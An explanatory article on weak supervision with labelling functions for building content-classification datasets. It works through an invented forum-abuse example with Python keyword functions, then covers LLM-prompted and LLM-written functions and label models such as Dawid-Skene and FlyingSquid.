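# Weak supervision with labelling functions: building content-classification datasets, and how label errors affect the classifiers trained on them

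## What weak supervision is and the terms it uses

Weak supervision is a way of labelling training data for a machine-learning model using short programs, called labelling functions, instead of people who read every item. A labelling function may be a keyword rule, a database lookup, an existing model or a prompt to a language model. For each item, it either gives a label or abstains, meaning it gives none. These labels are cheap, but a fair number of them are wrong. Most of the research on weak supervision is about how well a classifier can still perform when trained on them.

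A content classifier is a model that takes a comment, a video or a web page and returns a class for it, or a probability for each class. Online platforms use them to find posts that break their rules. According to *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), experts usually label items by following written guidelines, and developers then train a model on the labelled items to flag new posts.

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that check TikTok videos for sexually suggestive content, clickbait and other problems. Much larger models, running offline, now supply some of the labels used to train the small ones. One version of the labeller for sexually suggestive content asks a language model that can also process images 17 separate yes-or-no questions about a video, and marks the video as a violation if any answer is yes. Each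 question is in effect a labelling function, though the company does not use the term. Developers of language models also need content classifiers. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of the openly released model Apertus scored web documents in nine languages for toxicity and removed the worst-scoring 5% in each language from the training data.

### What hand labels cost

Training a classifier to detect abuse means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on example content. Because people can phrase the same insult in many ways, it needs a great many examples. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *Snorkel*, put the number for modern neural networks at tens of thousands to millions. TikTok's training sets are at the top of that range, with between 1 and 5 million human-labelled videos for each kind of violation. The amount of data still mattered at this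 scale. When Chen and colleagues cut the training data for sexually suggestive content to a fifth, the share of violations the model could find fell from 63.0% to 55.2%, measured at the setting where half of its flags were correct.

A person takes roughly ten seconds to a little over a minute to assign each label. Crowd workers needed about 10 seconds to judge whether a news sentence presents two people as married, according to Ratner and colleagues. Hate speech takes longer to label, and experts averaged 45 seconds per tweet for *THOS* (2023), a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. TikTok's reviewers take 35 to 80 seconds per video. For *ToxicTone* (2025), a collection of toxic speech in Mandarin, 11 people spent around 900 hours labelling. The work may also need repeating when guidelines change. TikTok often revises its guidelines monthly and must retrain its annotators each time, whereas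 someone using labelling functions can edit the program and run it again.

In an invented example, a forum has 100,000 unlabelled comments, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its moderators want a classifier that finds the abusive ones. Reading every comment would take them about 280 hours at 10 seconds each, or 1,250 hours at 45 seconds each. Reading a random sample would take less time, but only about one comment in ten would be abusive, so they would have to read about 10,000 comments to collect 1,000 abusive ones.

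One abusive comment in ten is plausible for a real forum, though perhaps high. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to screen Reddit conversations about major news events, and it classified around 10% of them as toxic. Language models tend to label too much text as toxic, so the true share may have been lower. The project also shows how researchers now divide labelling between people and models, with native speakers labelling a test set of just under 3,000 comments and GPT-4o labelling the 125,000 training comments.

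A gold label is a label that a careful human reader has set and that researchers treat as correct. Even when programs do most of the labelling, researchers still need gold labels to find out how often the programs are wrong.

### Votes, a combined label and a classifier

The method has three steps. First, people who know the subject write labelling functions. They usually keep a small set of gold-labelled items, called the development set, for ideas and for checking. A function can be very simple. Ratner and colleagues describe one for finding sentences in medical papers that report a chemical causing a disease. It looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first and "false" if the disease comes first, and it abstains if the word is missing. Second, the developers run every function over every unlabelled item. This produces a table with a row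 for each item and a column for each function, so the forum's three functions would fill a table of 100,000 rows and three columns. Many of the cells will be abstentions. The coverage of a function, or of a set of functions, is the share of items it labels.

In the second step, a label model turns each row of votes into one label. The simplest label model takes the majority vote. More complex ones use how the functions agree and disagree to estimate each function's accuracy without gold labels, then give the more accurate functions more weight. They usually output a soft label, which is a probability, such as a 0.7 probability that a text is abusive. Any label that comes from one function or a combination of them is called a weak label.

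The third step trains the end classifier, the model that the forum will use, on the comments and their weak labels. If a comment has a soft label of 0.7, the training error for that comment is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on the classifier's error if the comment were abusive and 30% on its error if the comment were harmless.

The third step, training the end classifier, makes it possible to label comments that the functions don't cover. The functions and the label model can label new comments themselves, but when every function abstains, the label model has no votes to combine. The end classifier works from the whole text, so it can label any comment. Suppose that comments containing slurs also tend to contain phrases like "nobody wants you here". A keyword function detects only the slur. A classifier trained on thousands of such comments learns to treat the phrase as a sign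 of abuse too, and can then flag a comment that has the phrase but no slur.

Ratner and colleagues give an example from the medical papers: "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." All 33 of their labelling functions abstained on whether this sentence links magnesium to the disease, but a neural network trained on the weak labels correctly marked it as a link.

The third step also lets the functions use information that the classifier doesn't have. In the same work, radiologists helped write functions that read the text reports on lung X-rays, and the resulting labels were used to train a classifier that uses only the images. That classifier ranked a random abnormal image above a random normal one 72% of the time, compared with 76% for a classifier trained on hand labels.

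### From word lists to Snorkel

Labelling text by word list dates back to at least 1961, when Philip Stone and colleagues at Harvard developed the General Inquirer, which analysed texts with dictionaries that sorted words into categories. Such lists are still used. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) includes a list of sexual vocabulary, which helped to clean the large web text collection C4, among the documented filters for training data.

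Distant supervision replaced the word list with a database of known facts. *Knowledge Base Population using Semantic Label Propagation* (2015) traces it to researchers who matched entries in the Yeast Protein Database to research articles. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) named the approach and applied it to Freebase, a general database of people, places and things. In an example from *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022), Freebase records that Barack and Michelle Obama are married, so a sentence that names both becomes a positive example of marriage. A sentence about the two of them attending a concert gets the same label, even though it isn't about their marriage.

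Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, brought these techniques under one definition. A keyword rule, a database lookup and a single human annotator are all treated as functions that return 1, −1, or 0 to abstain, and a statistical model estimates how accurate each one is. With most methods, the number of hand labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the target error, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, error falls at the same rate as unlabelled items are added, even with a fixed number of functions.

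One of those assumptions, a strong one, is that the text gives no further information about the true class once the functions' votes are known. If this were literally true, the end classifier could learn nothing about items on which every function abstains, which are the items it is supposed to help with. The case for the third step therefore rests more on experiments than on this proof.

Snorkel, the software that put all three steps into one system, followed in 2017. By 2019 its users included Google, Intel and Stanford Hospital.

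Some authors also use "weak supervision" to mean semi-supervised learning, in which developers have gold labels for a few items and rely on a general assumption, such as that similar items belong to the same class, to make use of a large number of unlabelled ones. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes the two approaches by what experts contribute. In semi-supervised learning, experts provide only the first few labels, while with labelling functions they supply knowledge of the subject in the form of rules. The forum's moderators could do either, or both. The longer name in the title of *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) avoids the confusion.

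### Precision, recall and prevalence

Suppose that some classifier, imagined here only to fix the terms, has gone through the whole forum and flagged 8,000 comments.

| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 88,000 | 92,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, here 6,000 of 8,000, or 75%. Recall is the share of abusive comments that the classifier flagged, here 6,000 of 10,000, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the one comment it scores highest.

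Prevalence is the share of all items that belong to the class sought, here 10%. At a prevalence this low, accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide. The classifier in the table is right 94% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 90%.

Precision also depends on prevalence. Chen and colleagues tested their labellers on sets in which about half of the videos were violations. On sexually suggestive content, one labeller found 67.5% of the violations and wrongly flagged 8.6% of the other videos, for a precision of 88%. If 100 of 1,000 videos were violations, roughly the proportion in the company's training data, the same rates would flag about 68 violations and 77 non-violating videos, and precision would drop to about 47%.

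These measures also help show what the end classifier adds. On four text tasks, Ratner and colleagues found that its recall was an average of 43% higher, in relative terms, than that of the label model alone. On the medical papers, recall rose from 30.4% to 54.3% and precision fell from 52.3% to 38.8%, but F1 rose from 38.5% to 45.3%. On the task of finding married couples in the news, however, the label model already had a recall of 62%. The end classifier did not increase it, and F1 fell from 57.4% to 54.2%.

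### Three kinds of label error

The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong, either overall or within one class. If the forum used the verdicts in the table as training labels, 6,000 of 100,000 would be wrong, an overall noise rate of 6%. The rate would be 40% within the abusive class and about 2% within the harmless class.

Random noise affects every label with the same probability. If a software fault randomly flipped 5% of the forum's correct labels, 500 abusive comments would be labelled "harmless" and 4,500 harmless comments would be labelled "abusive". Almost a third of the 14,000 comments then labelled "abusive" would be harmless.

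Under class-conditional noise, the chance of an error depends only on the item's true class. For example, hurried annotators might miss 20% of abusive comments and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones as abusive, whatever the comments' wording.

Feature-dependent noise varies with the content of the item. A keyword rule that labels every comment containing a slur as abusive will be wrong each time a member quotes the slur to report it. More comments would not average this error out, because the rule would repeat it on every new quotation. Labelling functions are prone to such errors because they treat the same wording the same way every time. Models that label content also have uneven errors. TikTok's labeller for sexually suggestive content wrongly flagged 8.6% of innocent videos overall, but 13.2% in the language group where it did worst.

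## Writing the labelling functions

A labelling function repeats its mistakes, so its author has to find them by reading comments. Authors usually start by reading the gold-labelled comments in the development set, noting the words and writing habits that set one class apart, and turning each into a short function. They run the function over the unlabelled comments to see how many it labels, check its votes against the gold labels, and revise it before reading more comments and writing the next function.

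The development set can be small. Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models in the Loop*, assume a few dozen to a few hundred items. In the four text tasks of Ratner and colleagues, it held between 888 and 2,796 items. People can write functions quickly once they know the software. Ratner and colleagues taught 15 researchers in one day, including two and a half hours for writing functions. The group produced 125 functions for finding married couples in the news, or about eight each.

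### The forum's three functions

Suppose the forum's moderators gold-label 500 random comments, of which about 50 are abusive. They notice a few recurring insults and some direct threats. They also notice that people who write "thank you" or "good point" are rarely abusive in the same comment. They write three functions in Python, with longer lists of phrases than there is room for here:

```python
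import re

ABUSIVE, HARMLESS, ABSTAIN = 1, 0, -1

INSULTS = r"\b(idiot|moron|loser|scum|pathetic)\b"
THREATS = r"\b(i will|i'll|we will|we'll) (find|hurt|kill) you\b"
POLITE  = r"\b(thanks|thank you|please|good point|i agree)\b"

def insult_list(comment):
    return ABUSIVE if re.search(INSULTS, comment.lower()) else ABSTAIN

def threat_pattern(comment):
    return ABUSIVE if re.search(THREATS, comment.lower()) else ABSTAIN

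def polite_phrase(comment):
    return HARMLESS if re.search(POLITE, comment.lower()) else ABSTAIN
```

The table gives invented rates for the three functions over the forum's 10,000 abusive and 90,000 harmless comments.

| Function | Its vote | Abusive comments it labels | Harmless comments it labels | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult list | abusive | 5,000 (50%) | 2,700 (3%) | 7.7% | 65% |
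| Threat pattern | abusive | 2,000 (20%) | 450 (0.5%) | 2.5% | 82% |
| Polite-phrase pattern | harmless | 500 (5%) | 36,000 (40%) | 36.5% | 99% |

The insult list flags "I was an idiot to buy this phone" and a member's complaint that somebody called her a moron. The threat pattern flags "I'll find you a better link". The polite-phrase pattern labels "Please do us all a favour and leave" as harmless.

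The moderators need the third function because a classifier needs harmless training examples as well as abusive ones, and the first two functions can only vote "abusive". Treating every comment without a vote as harmless would mislabel 4,000 abusive comments, the 40% that the insult list and the threat pattern together miss. The polite-phrase pattern mislabels only 500. Smith and colleagues give a real example of a function for the negative class, taken from WRENCH, a collection of datasets with ready-made labelling functions that researchers use to compare methods. If a word such as "mother" or "brother" appears between two people's names, the function votes that the two aren't married.

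High precision is easier to reach for a function that votes "harmless", because random "harmless" votes would be right 90% of the time. The polite-phrase pattern beats that rate, with about one error in 70 votes. The insult list's precision is lower, at 65%, but random "abusive" votes would be right only 10% of the time.

### Reading the votes and revising

*ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling functions by their coverage, overlap and conflict, none of which requires gold labels. Overlap is the share of items that at least two functions label, and conflict is the share to which functions assign different classes.

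For the forum, these figures depend on how often the functions vote on the same comments. The simplest assumption is that, within each class, the functions vote or abstain independently of one another. All three then abstain on about 56% of comments, including 38% of the abusive ones, so their joint coverage is about 44%. Overlap is 2.5% and conflict is 1.6%.

Authors can use these figures to decide what to read next. Here coverage is low, so the moderators should read some of the 55,900 comments without a vote. About 7 in 100 of these are abusive, and they will contain either insults missing from the list or no insulting word at all. The 1,555 comments with conflicting votes are also worth reading. About four in five are harmless. One example is "Thanks for removing the comment that called me an idiot", which suggests that the insult list should abstain after "called me". The low overlap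 is a problem for the next step because it leaves the label model few votes to compare.

Estimating precision does require gold labels, and a random development set may contain too few comments that the labelling function votes on. The threat pattern would vote on only about 12 of the 500 comments, too few to tell a precision of 82% from one of 65%. The moderators would do better to read a random sample of 100 from the 2,450 comments that the pattern flags. This gives a fair estimate of precision, though it doesn't measure how many threats the pattern misses.

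Suppose a first draft of the insult list also contained "sick" and "trash". It caught 52% of the abusive comments, but it also flagged 9% of the harmless ones, many of them about illness or recycling, so its precision was only 39%. Removing the two words made the list miss 200 more abusive comments but flag 5,400 fewer harmless ones.

An author who revises a function until it does well on the development set can no longer use that set to judge it fairly. Ratner and colleagues therefore kept a separate test set, labelled by people who had not worked on the functions.

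### What different types of function catch and miss

Keyword and pattern functions, like the forum's three, tend to be precise but narrow. WRENCH has 73 functions for spotting spam text messages. According to Huang and colleagues, they are right 97% of the time on average when they vote, but the average function votes on only 0.7% of the messages, and all 73 together cover 40.5%. Such functions miss misspellings and paraphrases, and they mislabel text that uses a listed word in another sense.

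A function can also ignore the text and use an item's source, such as the address of a web page. For the forum, a function could vote "abusive" on every comment from an account that moderators later suspended for abuse. This would catch abusive comments whose wording nobody had thought to list. It would also mislabel all the ordinary comments those members wrote, and a classifier trained on these labels might learn to treat their favourite topics as signs of abuse.

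Lookup functions check an item against an existing list or database. To find chemicals that cause diseases, Ratner and colleagues used a database that separates pairs in which the chemical causes the disease from pairs in which it treats the disease. They made one function from each part, the first voting "true" and the second "false". Lookups find facts however a sentence words them, but they also mislabel sentences like the one about the Obamas at a concert. Both effects showed up when Ratner and colleagues added functions one type at a time. With text patterns alone, the end classifier had a precision of 42.3% and a recall of 42.4%. Adding lookups raised recall to 54.1% and lowered precision to 37.5%, which raised F1 by 2 points. Rules about where in the document the two names appear raised it by another point. On the forum, the moderators could compare new comments with those they have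 already removed, but this would risk mislabelling comments that resemble ones removed for being off topic.

An existing model can serve as a labelling function even if it isn't good enough to do the whole job. The forum might borrow a classifier trained on abusive comments from a newspaper's site. It would recognise many phrasings that a keyword list would miss, but it would also repeat the mistakes it learned there, and it may make new ones because gamers write differently from newspaper readers.

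A classifier used as a labelling function gives an answer for every comment, so the function's author has to make it abstain, usually by ignoring any answer below a chosen probability. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of its system, EXPONA, one with functions that could abstain and one with functions that always had to vote. Allowing abstention raised the end classifier's F1 for spotting spam among YouTube comments from 78.2% to 87.0%. The gains on news topics and financial sentiment were 3.1 and 2.1 points. In both versions, at least one function voted on every example, so the gains came entirely from leaving out bad guesses.

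### Prompts as labelling functions

A prompt to a language model becomes a labelling function once someone maps each possible answer to a label or an abstention. Smith and colleagues did this to detect spam in YouTube comments. One of their prompts asks whether the comment tells the reader to do something. A "yes" counts as a vote for spam, but a "no" counts as an abstention because plenty of spam doesn't ask the reader to do anything. Another prompt asks whether the comment refers to the writer's own channel, which people can phrase in far more ways than a keyword list could cover.

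Prompts match text more loosely than code does, even when they ask about exact words. One WRENCH function searches for variations of "check out". Everything it flags is spam, but it finds only 45% of the spam. Smith and colleagues instead asked a language model whether each comment contained the words "check out". Its matches also included comments that only meant something similar. Recall rose to 58% and precision fell to 76%.

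They translated all the WRENCH functions for three tasks into prompts in this way, combined the answers with a label model, and trained an end classifier on the result. For comparison, they trained one classifier of the same kind on the answers to a single direct question, such as "Is the following comment spam?", and another on the votes of the original coded functions. The table shows the results with T0++, an openly available language model with 11 billion parameters.

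| Task | One direct question | Several narrow prompts | Coded functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam (accuracy) | 58.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Text-message spam (F1) | 83.2% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Married couples (F1) | 41.5% | 62.9% | 37.9% |

Narrow prompts did much better than the direct question on all three tasks, though the direct question was a weak baseline because it didn't define spam. Narrow prompts also beat the coded functions by an average of 7.1 points, but all of that gain came from the married-couples task, and the coded functions did slightly better on both spam tasks. With three versions of GPT-3, narrow prompts consistently beat the direct question only on the YouTube task.

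The answers also needed correcting, because a language model may lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the comment says. Smith and colleagues measured this lean by sending each prompt with an empty or meaningless comment, then adjusted the model's probabilities to cancel it. Without the adjustment, the classifiers trained on answers from one GPT-3 version found no spam texts and no married couples. With it, their F1 scores were 65.7% for spam and 41.0% for married couples.

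These models are years out of date, and a current one could label every comment directly from the forum's written rules. But people still use narrow questions, as TikTok does with its 17 questions about sexually suggestive videos. Such questions let developers see which part of a rule produced a label, and they can cover specific cases that the coded functions miss. For example, keyword lists can't reliably tell a quotation from an attack, so the forum's moderators could ask a model, "Is the writer quoting an insult in order to complain about it?", and count "yes" as a vote for "harmless".

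### Functions that a language model writes

A prompted function calls the language model once for every comment. If the model writes the code of a function instead, one call is enough, and the function can then run on any number of comments with very little compute. People can also read and correct the code.

ScriptoriumWS, an early attempt from 2023, used Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI. Its functions were often far too broad. Huang and colleagues asked for one that would return 1 for a spam comment, 0 for an ordinary one and −1 if it couldn't classify the comment. Codex's function returns 1 if the comment contains "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and 0 if it doesn't. It would mark "I like this song" as spam, and it never returns −1.

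With plain prompts like this one, the average generated function covered 59% of YouTube comments and was 65% accurate, while the average WRENCH function covered 17% and was 83% accurate. Average accuracy fell on four of the six datasets. On the married-couples dataset it rose from 59% to 81%, but always voting "not married" would score about 93%. Huang and colleagues also used the generated functions to label only the items on which all the human-written functions had abstained. This improved the end classifier on three datasets and made it worse on the other three, never by more than about 4 points.

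The same group's next system, Alchemist, did better with newer models (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2024, *The ALCHEmist*). It gave the model a description of the task, the meaning of each label and the first line of the function, and asked for ten programs per task. Labelling 7,569 medical documents one by one with GPT-4 would have cost over $1,200, while having it write ten programs cost $0.70. Quality depended heavily on which model wrote the programs. On all four datasets that Alchemist shared with WRENCH, classifiers trained on labels from GPT-4's ten programs beat those trained on labels from the human-written functions. For text-message spam, the ten programs replaced 73 human-written functions. GPT-3.5's programs for judging whether a business review is positive were 19 points worse than the human-written ones.

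### EXPONA and DALL

Keyword rules fail when the meaning isn't in the keywords, whoever writes them. Lam and colleagues give an example of a business review in which the customer reports that the place is no longer open to the public, that its website is out of date, and that the storefront still lists opening hours. The review is plainly a complaint, but it contains no word like "terrible" or "overpriced". No function from Alchemist voted on it, nor did any from DataSculpt, the system evaluated in *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023), which repeatedly shows a language model some examples and asks it for functions.

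EXPONA is designed to catch such cases by combining three kinds of function. It starts from a seed set of gold labels, usually about 1.5% of the data. The first kind are keyword rules written by GPT-4.1. The second are small classifiers that use how often words occur, and the third are small classifiers that use a numerical summary of each text's meaning, computed by an existing language model called BERT. EXPONA trains each classifier on a random part of the seed set and sets a probability below which the classifier abstains. It then tests every function on the seed set and discards any that is less than 90% as accurate as the best of its kind. It generates replacements, keeping at most 20 functions of each kind, and a label model combines their votes.

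Lam and colleagues tested EXPONA on eleven datasets, including spam, film and business reviews, news topics and biomedical papers. Its functions covered 98.9% of items on average. On every dataset, the classifier trained on its labels matched or beat those from Alchemist, DataSculpt and several methods that use no language model.

EXPONA beat a small classifier trained on the seed set alone, with no labelling functions, by an average of about 4 points of F1. Most of that gain came from YouTube spam, where the seed set had just 18 comments, and from financial sentiment, where it had 87 examples. On the other nine datasets, the average gain was about 2 points. The seed-only classifier also beat Alchemist on seven of the eleven datasets. So a good part of EXPONA's success comes from its gold labels, which train two of its three kinds of labelling function and filter all of them.

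Mixing kinds of function also helped, but not by much. On the three datasets where Lam and colleagues tried each kind separately, all three together beat the best single kind by 0.3 to 3.6 points. More functions weren't always better. On a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, going from 20 to 40 functions of each kind raised coverage but made the labels worse. For financial sentiment, DataSculpt produced 185 functions to Alchemist's 15, but DataSculpt's combined labels were less accurate on the items they covered.

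EXPONA runs without a person once it has its seed labels. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a person in charge and has a language model make suggestions. Users collect phrases into named groups and write rules over the groups, without writing code. For example, "agree with", "trust" and "back up" might form a group called "support". One rule labels the writer as in favour if a phrase from "support" appears, and another labels the writer as against if a negation comes before the phrase. Both rules match "I do not agree with Smith being president", but the longer one takes priority, so the function votes "against".

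DALL then picks items for the user to check. It trains a classifier on the current labels and selects the 10% of items for which the classifier's scores for the top two classes are closest. It can also select the 10% on which the functions disagree most, or every item on which they all abstained. For these items, the language model suggests a label with reasons, more phrases for the groups, and new functions, which the user can accept or reject.

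Li and colleagues ran a study with 36 people, some of whom used DALL while others wrote functions in Snorkel or labelled by hand. GPT-3.5 Turbo also labelled the data by itself. On 370 restaurant reviews, DALL's users were about as accurate as the hand labellers and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and clearly more accurate than the Snorkel users. On 10,000 tweets, DALL's users reached 85% accuracy sooner than any of the alternatives. People who could reuse the functions they had written for the restaurant reviews also reached 85% quickly.

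A second study, in which 18 people worked with news articles, tested which parts of DALL mattered. People who could only write functions progressed quickly at first and then stalled. They reported that the system kept showing them articles their functions already covered. Accuracy rose when DALL picked the articles. It rose further, and the work took less time, when the language model also made suggestions.

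The groups were small, with nine people each in the first study and about six in the second. All the participants in the first study had a background in computer science, and the second study drew on the same people. The results therefore don't show whether a forum moderator who can't program would do as well, even though no-code systems are meant for such people. A few participants found the rules hard to understand at first. A good deal of abuse also relies on implied meaning or on several sentences read together, and rules built from phrases handle both poorly.

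### When functions fail together

Labelling functions are most useful when they make different mistakes. People often write functions that make the same mistakes, without realising it. Ratner and colleagues saw users write several near-copies of one pattern, run the same check on a text and on the dictionary forms of its words, and look up facts in overlapping databases. A label model that treats these functions as independent counts the same mistake several times.

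The risk is greater when one language model writes or answers every labelling function. Suppose a new insult for a group of people is spreading on the forum and the model doesn't recognise it. The model will leave the word out of its keyword list and answer "no" when prompted to judge whether a comment containing it insults anyone. In a system like DALL, every rule that uses the model's list of insults would have the same gap unless a moderator spotted it.

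The model may also write a program that relies on the wrong clue. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a program to tell water birds from land birds in photographs, it wrote one that compares the amounts of blue and green, and so classifies the background instead of the bird. A second program based on the same clue would have agreed with the first, even where it was wrong. Programs that Claude 3 wrote for the same task classified 78% of the photographs correctly overall, but only 2% in the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

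Smith and colleagues measured how often two prompts gave the same wrong answer. Prompts to one of the GPT-3 versions agreed strongly with each other, and some GPT-3 prompts gave the same answer to every comment. T0++'s prompts shared fewer errors, and its end classifiers were also the best. That fits the idea that varied errors help, but T0++ was also the better model on these tasks, which could explain the result. Huang and colleagues pooled Alchemist programs from several differently worded prompts and found that the combined labels tended to improve as they added more. But this increased the number of programs as well as their variety, so the larger number could also explain the improvement.

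The forum's moderators can check whether two functions err independently. If the insult list and the threat pattern do, they will both flag about 1,000 abusive comments and only about 14 harmless ones. The moderators should then find about three harmless comments in a random sample of 200 that both functions flag. If they find 40, perhaps mostly song lyrics, the two functions share a mistake.

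## Combining the votes into one label

The forum's three functions give about 44,100 of its 100,000 comments at least one vote. Most of these have a single vote, and the rest have votes that either agree or conflict. Label models differ mainly in how much weight they give each function when combining votes.

### Majority vote

Majority vote counts the votes on a comment, ignores abstentions and picks the class with more votes. It doesn't estimate the accuracy of each labelling function, so errors in such estimates can't affect its labels.

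The obvious weakness of this method is that votes can tie. "Thanks for removing the comment that called me an idiot" gets a "harmless" vote from the polite-phrase pattern and an "abusive" vote from the insult list. About 1,500 of the forum's comments have a tie like this. Developers can leave them out of the training data, label each one at random, or give them all the more common label.

Majority vote also treats a weak vote like a strong one. It labels a comment "abusive" if only the insult list flags it, although 30% of such comments are harmless. It gives the same label to comments that both the insult list and the threat pattern flag, and less than 1% of those are harmless.

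### Weighing each vote

A probabilistic label model starts from the prevalence and adjusts it for each function's vote or abstention. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that a comment is abusive divided by the probability that it is harmless. Before any votes, the odds for a comment on the forum are 10,000 to 90,000, or 1 to 9.

Each function's output then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that output if the comment is abusive divided by its probability if the comment is harmless. The insult list flags 50% of abusive comments and 3% of harmless ones, so its vote multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.03, or about 16.67. It abstains on 50% of abusive comments and 97% of harmless ones, so an abstention roughly halves the odds.

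| Function | Ratio if it votes | Ratio if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Insult list | 0.50/0.03 = 16.67 | 0.50/0.97 = 0.515 |
| Threat pattern | 0.20/0.005 = 40 | 0.80/0.995 = 0.804 |
| Polite-phrase pattern | 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 | 0.95/0.60 = 1.583 |

For a comment that only the insult list flags, the calculation is:

odds = 1/9 × 16.67 × 0.804 × 1.583 ≈ 2.36

probability = 2.36 / (1 + 2.36) ≈ 0.70

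Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the functions vote independently within each class, as we assume the forum's functions do. The next table shows the result of the same calculation for every possible pattern of votes.

| Functions that vote | Comments | Probability of abuse | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult list | 5,412 | 0.70 | abusive |
| Threat pattern | 1,212 | 0.78 | abusive |
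| Insult list and threat pattern | 958 | 0.99 | abusive |
| Insult list and polite phrase | 1,275 | 0.16 | tie |
| Threat pattern and polite phrase | 225 | 0.22 | tie |
| All three | 55 | 0.90 | abusive |
| Polite phrase | 34,945 | 0.01 | harmless |
| None | 55,918 | 0.07 | no label |

When the insult list and the polite-phrase pattern conflict, the insult list has the stronger vote. It multiplies the odds that the comment is harmful by about 17, while the polite phrase divides them by 8. The comment is still probably harmless, because the odds started at 1 to 9 and the two votes together only about double them.

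This is still a form of voting, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each function's vote is weighted by the logarithm of its ratio. The result is a soft label, so the end classifier can learn more from a comment labelled 0.99 than from one labelled 0.70.

### Learning the rates without gold labels

The moderators don't know the rates this calculation needs, and their 500 gold-labelled comments are too few to measure every rate. The threat pattern, for example, would flag only about two of the 450 harmless comments in that set. Label models instead estimate the rates from the votes on all 100,000 comments. This is possible because functions that make independent errors agree more often when they are more accurate.

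In the 2016 data programming model of Ratner and colleagues, each labelling function votes on any given item with probability β, and when it votes, it is right with probability α. It votes correctly with probability βα, votes wrongly with probability β(1 − α), and abstains with probability 1 − β. If the functions are independent, the probability of a particular set of votes on an item is the product of these terms, one per function.

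That product depends on the item's true class, which is unknown. The model therefore computes it for both possible classes and takes a simple average, because it assumes that the classes are equally common. This gives the overall probability of seeing that row of votes. The fitting procedure, called maximum-likelihood estimation, then searches for the values of α and β that make the observed table of votes as probable as possible.

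This simple version would work poorly on the forum because it assumes that half of all comments are abusive and that a function abstains equally often on both classes. Even with the correct precisions for the insult list (65%) and the threat pattern (82%), it would give a comment that both functions flag a 0.89 probability of being abusive, when the right figure is 0.99. The rarity of abuse already lowers each function's precision, so combining the precisions this way counts that rarity twice.

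In 1979, before labelling functions existed, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of human observers without an answer key. Developers now use it as a label model called Dawid-Skene. It estimates each labeller's error rates separately for each true class. If abstaining counts as one of the possible answers, these are the rates the forum's calculation needs.

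Dawid-Skene starts with a guess at every label and computes how often each function votes on the comments guessed to be abusive and on those guessed to be harmless. It then uses these rates to recompute each comment's probability of abuse, and repeats both calculations until the results barely change.

On the forum, it could start by treating the 7,637 comments with an "abusive" majority as abusive and all the others as harmless. The insult list then appears to flag 84% of abusive comments and 1.4% of harmless ones. The estimates change to 77% and 2.1% on the second pass and 73% and 2.6% on the third, moving towards the true rates of 50% and 3%.

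The forum's votes contain just enough information for this. Three functions that each vote or abstain can produce eight patterns. The shares of comments with each pattern must add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely two rates for each function and the prevalence, which leaves no information to test whether the functions are independent.

### The triplet method

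*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced FlyingSquid, a label model that replaces the repeated passes with a direct formula and works on three labelling functions at a time.

Suppose there are three functions that always vote, and that both their votes and the true labels are coded as +1 for "abusive" and −1 for "harmless". A function's vote multiplied by the true label is +1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product, *a*, is 1 for a function that is always right and 0 for one that votes by coin toss. The function's accuracy is (1 + *a*)/2.

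Nobody can observe *a* directly without gold labels. But anyone can multiply two functions' votes together and take the average over all items. If the functions err independently, this average equals the product of their two values of *a*, because the truth multiplied by itself is always 1. Suppose the three averages are:

a₁a₂ = 0.48

a₁a₃ = 0.40

a₂a₃ = 0.30

Multiplying the top two equations and dividing by the bottom one leaves only the first function:

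a₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64

So a₁ is 0.8, and the first function is right 90% of the time. Then a₂ is 0.6 and a₃ is 0.5, so the other two are right 80% and 75% of the time. As a check, the first two functions should both be right on 72% of items and both wrong on 2%. They should therefore agree on 74% and disagree on 26%, and the difference matches the observed 0.48.

With more than three functions, each function belongs to several triplets, and each triplet gives a slightly different estimate of the function's accuracy. FlyingSquid takes the mean or median of these estimates. Using single randomly chosen triplets instead made results 23.8 points worse on average. The estimates are unstable when the functions' accuracy is close to chance, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

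FlyingSquid's main benefit is speed. Fu and colleagues report that, on a task of finding married couples in the news, it estimated the labelling functions' accuracies in 0.017 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a data programming model. It is fast enough to update its estimates continually as new items arrive, which could help a forum where new insults keep appearing.

### What these methods assume

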